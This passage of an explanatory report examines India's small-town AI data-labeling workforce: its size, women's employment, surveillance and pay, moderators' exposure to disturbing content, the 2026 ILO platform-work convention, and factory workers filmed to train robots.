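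Many of these graduates have more education than the job needs. Indu Nadarajan, who has a master's degree in mathematics, labels road markings, headlights and animals for NextWealth. Aiswarya Palaniswamy, who has a master's in data analytics, checks video frame by frame for Objectways. The founder of Objectways acknowledged to The New York Times that many of his positions don't require an engineering degree, and a team leader at Macgence, a labeling company in Noida, told ThePrint that basic English and computer literacy are enough. When someone with a master's in mathematics takes such a job, it is good evidence that there are few other jobs nearby.

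Better internet connections made the move to small towns possible. Anju Kumari, an annotator in rural Jharkhand, works over a fiber-optic network that Indian Railways laid. KS Viswanathan, a technology adviser who used to work for India's outsourcing trade association, cautioned that small-town connections and data centers aren't always as good as those in big cities. He considered clients' doubts a bigger obstacle than the equipment.

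Scry AI, an American company, estimates that at least 200,000 annotators work in India's villages and small towns, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times. The company says this is roughly half of the world's data-labeling workforce, which would mean only about 400,000 annotators worldwide, but the journalist Josh Dzieza had heard of "millions" by 2023. An older article by Context, a news site, estimated that India had 50,000 freelance and 20,000 full-time annotators. The industry has grown since then, and the estimates may define annotators differently, so 200,000 is plausible, but the claim about half the world's workforce probably isn't.

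### Women's employment

About 70% of DesiCrew's workers and 60% of NextWealth's are women, according to the two companies. Mannivannan J K, DesiCrew's chief executive, said it is the first salaried job for many of them. Amala Dhanapal of NextWealth, a tailor's daughter and the first graduate in her family, told AFP that the work had made her more financially independent.

Chandmani Kerketta, an annotator, said the job had helped her finish her studies. Villagers mocked her when she began, but she said they now look at her with pride when she rides past on her scooter. She still helps on her family's farm in Jharkhand, after working a night shift and sleeping a little.

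Women can earn this money without leaving home, which matters where families would object to a daughter moving to Bengaluru. The same restriction benefits employers, because a woman who can't move to a city for a better offer has little bargaining power. Companies regard women as "more likely to accept home-based or contract work", according to a Guardian report that The Week summarized.

### Targets, surveillance and disturbing material

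The harshest descriptions of office conditions come from ThePrint's 2026 reporting in Noida and Gurugram, two cities next to Delhi. Employees at Anolytics hand their phones to a guard when they arrive. They get 30 minutes for lunch, and one employee said a spreadsheet turns red if anyone is a minute late. Sunday is their only day off. Saurav, an economics graduate, earns 17,000 rupees a month after four years there and believes the company could replace him with a cheaper beginner at any time. In Gurugram, a 20-year-old annotator said software tracks her speed and accuracy and that she has no health insurance.

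A 19-year-old in Noida said that his company fires anyone who takes three days off in a row. Abhijai Srivastava of Cogito Tech, a sister company of Anolytics, denied this and said employees can take planned leave with a manager's approval. He confirmed that there is a rule about phones, which he said protects clients' confidential data. He doesn't address pay in the reply ThePrint quotes.

Objectways looks much better by comparison. Mohamed Afsar, who is 29 and the first in his family to attend college, has already been promoted to manager. Palaniswamy expects her job to last because "there will always be data". But some of the difference may come from who felt free to complain, since Objectways had let those reporters in, while ThePrint's reporter spoke to people hurrying to lunch. Rani N., who folds towels on camera all day at an Objectways studio, called the job "tolerable" and told AFP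 she feels as if she is always wearing a camera.

The Week, citing The Guardian, describes female annotators who view about 800 videos a day, many containing pornography, sexual assault, child abuse or graphic violence. Over an eight-hour shift, that would be one video every 36 seconds. The women's labels are used to train a model to block such content. They described disrupted sleep and emotional numbness, and confidentiality agreements often prevent them from talking to their families about what they have seen.

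Content moderators, who decide whether a post should stay online, have similar problems. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2025) found that moderators in India had low pay and little training, and rarely used mental health support where it existed. One of the researchers, Chatterjee, said workers are unlikely to complain during an employment crisis. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, links repeated exposure to the material moderators review with anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

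Nothing in Christopher's report suggests that the people who label towel videos see anything of this kind, though the generative AI staff at Objectways might.

### The 2026 convention on platform work

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted its first convention on platform work, which people get through apps and websites. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. India's government abstained, but the country's employer and worker delegates voted in favor, according to Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India's labour laws*.

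An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and India appears not to have ratified this one. These conventions normally take effect a year after two countries have ratified them, so this one is unlikely to be in force anywhere before mid-2027.

Whether the ILO's 2026 platform work convention covers annotators depends on how they get their work. Its definitions name no occupations, though Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the convention addresses. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains that to count as a platform, a business must use automated decision-making systems to organize or facilitate work. The work can be online, and the worker can be an employee or self-employed.

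Sriramyachandra, who sends her kitchen videos through an app, has a fairly good case for coverage if automated systems help decide which work she gets or which clips count. Kumar probably doesn't, because he is an employee in an ordinary outsourcing office. Two researchers at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru similarly argue in The Wire's *India Wants to Lead the AI Race* that rules for platforms can only partly protect data workers, since many of them work for outsourcing firms.

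The convention would give Sriramyachandra limited protection on pay. Its minimum-wage rule applies only to employees, and governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. India has no national minimum pay for gig workers either. She could ask for a review if an automated decision led the platform to withhold "any amount due". But Objectways pays only for usable footage and could argue that it owes nothing for a rejected clip.

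Before the vote, *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, 2026) asked for an explicit mention of mental health, limits on confidentiality agreements and pay for time spent waiting or training. The adopted article on health and safety covers "any other injuries" to workers' health but does not name mental health. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks an online worker should be able to stop looking at harmful content under a separate right to leave dangerous work. That right requires an "imminent and serious danger", which could be hard to prove when the harm builds up over thousands of videos.

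### Whether robots will take the jobs

Kavin, the Karur annotator, fears that robots will leave no jobs for people like him in five or ten years. His boss, Ravi Shankar, was more hopeful when he spoke separately to AFP about seven months after Christopher's report. He said some jobs are supposed to go "so humans can go and do better things", but AFP doesn't quote him on what those things would be.

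Robots could take over the folding, or AI the labeling, possibly at very different times. Prasanto Roy, a technology policy adviser, told ThePrint that annotation jobs will decline as AI absorbs more human knowledge. But Ramesh of NextWealth expects close to 100 million new jobs in training, checking and handling AI within three to five years. That seems very optimistic. NASSCOM, India's technology trade association, forecasts at most one million annotators serving the market from India by 2030.

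Low wages may protect manual workers in India for a while. A $20,000 robot would cost more than a Delhi tailor earns in eight years, even before repairs and electricity, so a factory owner would have little reason to buy one. But foreign clothing brands could buy their shirts from automated factories closer to their customers, and Indian tailors would then lose work even if Indian factories didn't automate.

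Some of those tailors have already worn cameras that could help train such robots. The startup Egolab.AI recorded workers at two garment factories near Delhi in 2026 and offered the owners free reports on how employees spent their time. A sample report flagged that 51% of idle time was spent socializing. The workers received a carton of mango drink, according to The India Forum.

One manager said that no worker kept the camera on for all eight hours. Veena Devi said hers hurt her head, and others complained of the heat. Sonu Kumar, a tailor, said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known the footage was for a robot. His supervisor had told him only that it was for "training". Workers at one of the factories also went on strike over pay during this period, so it is hard to tell how much their resistance to the cameras helped end the filming.

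Filming has continued elsewhere. Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026) reports that a video of garment workers with cameras on their heads spread widely in April 2026, and that India's oldest trade union objected that employers were adding to existing exploitation by using workers to build automation tools. By July, thousands of Indian factory workers were wearing body cameras to train humanoid robots, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026).
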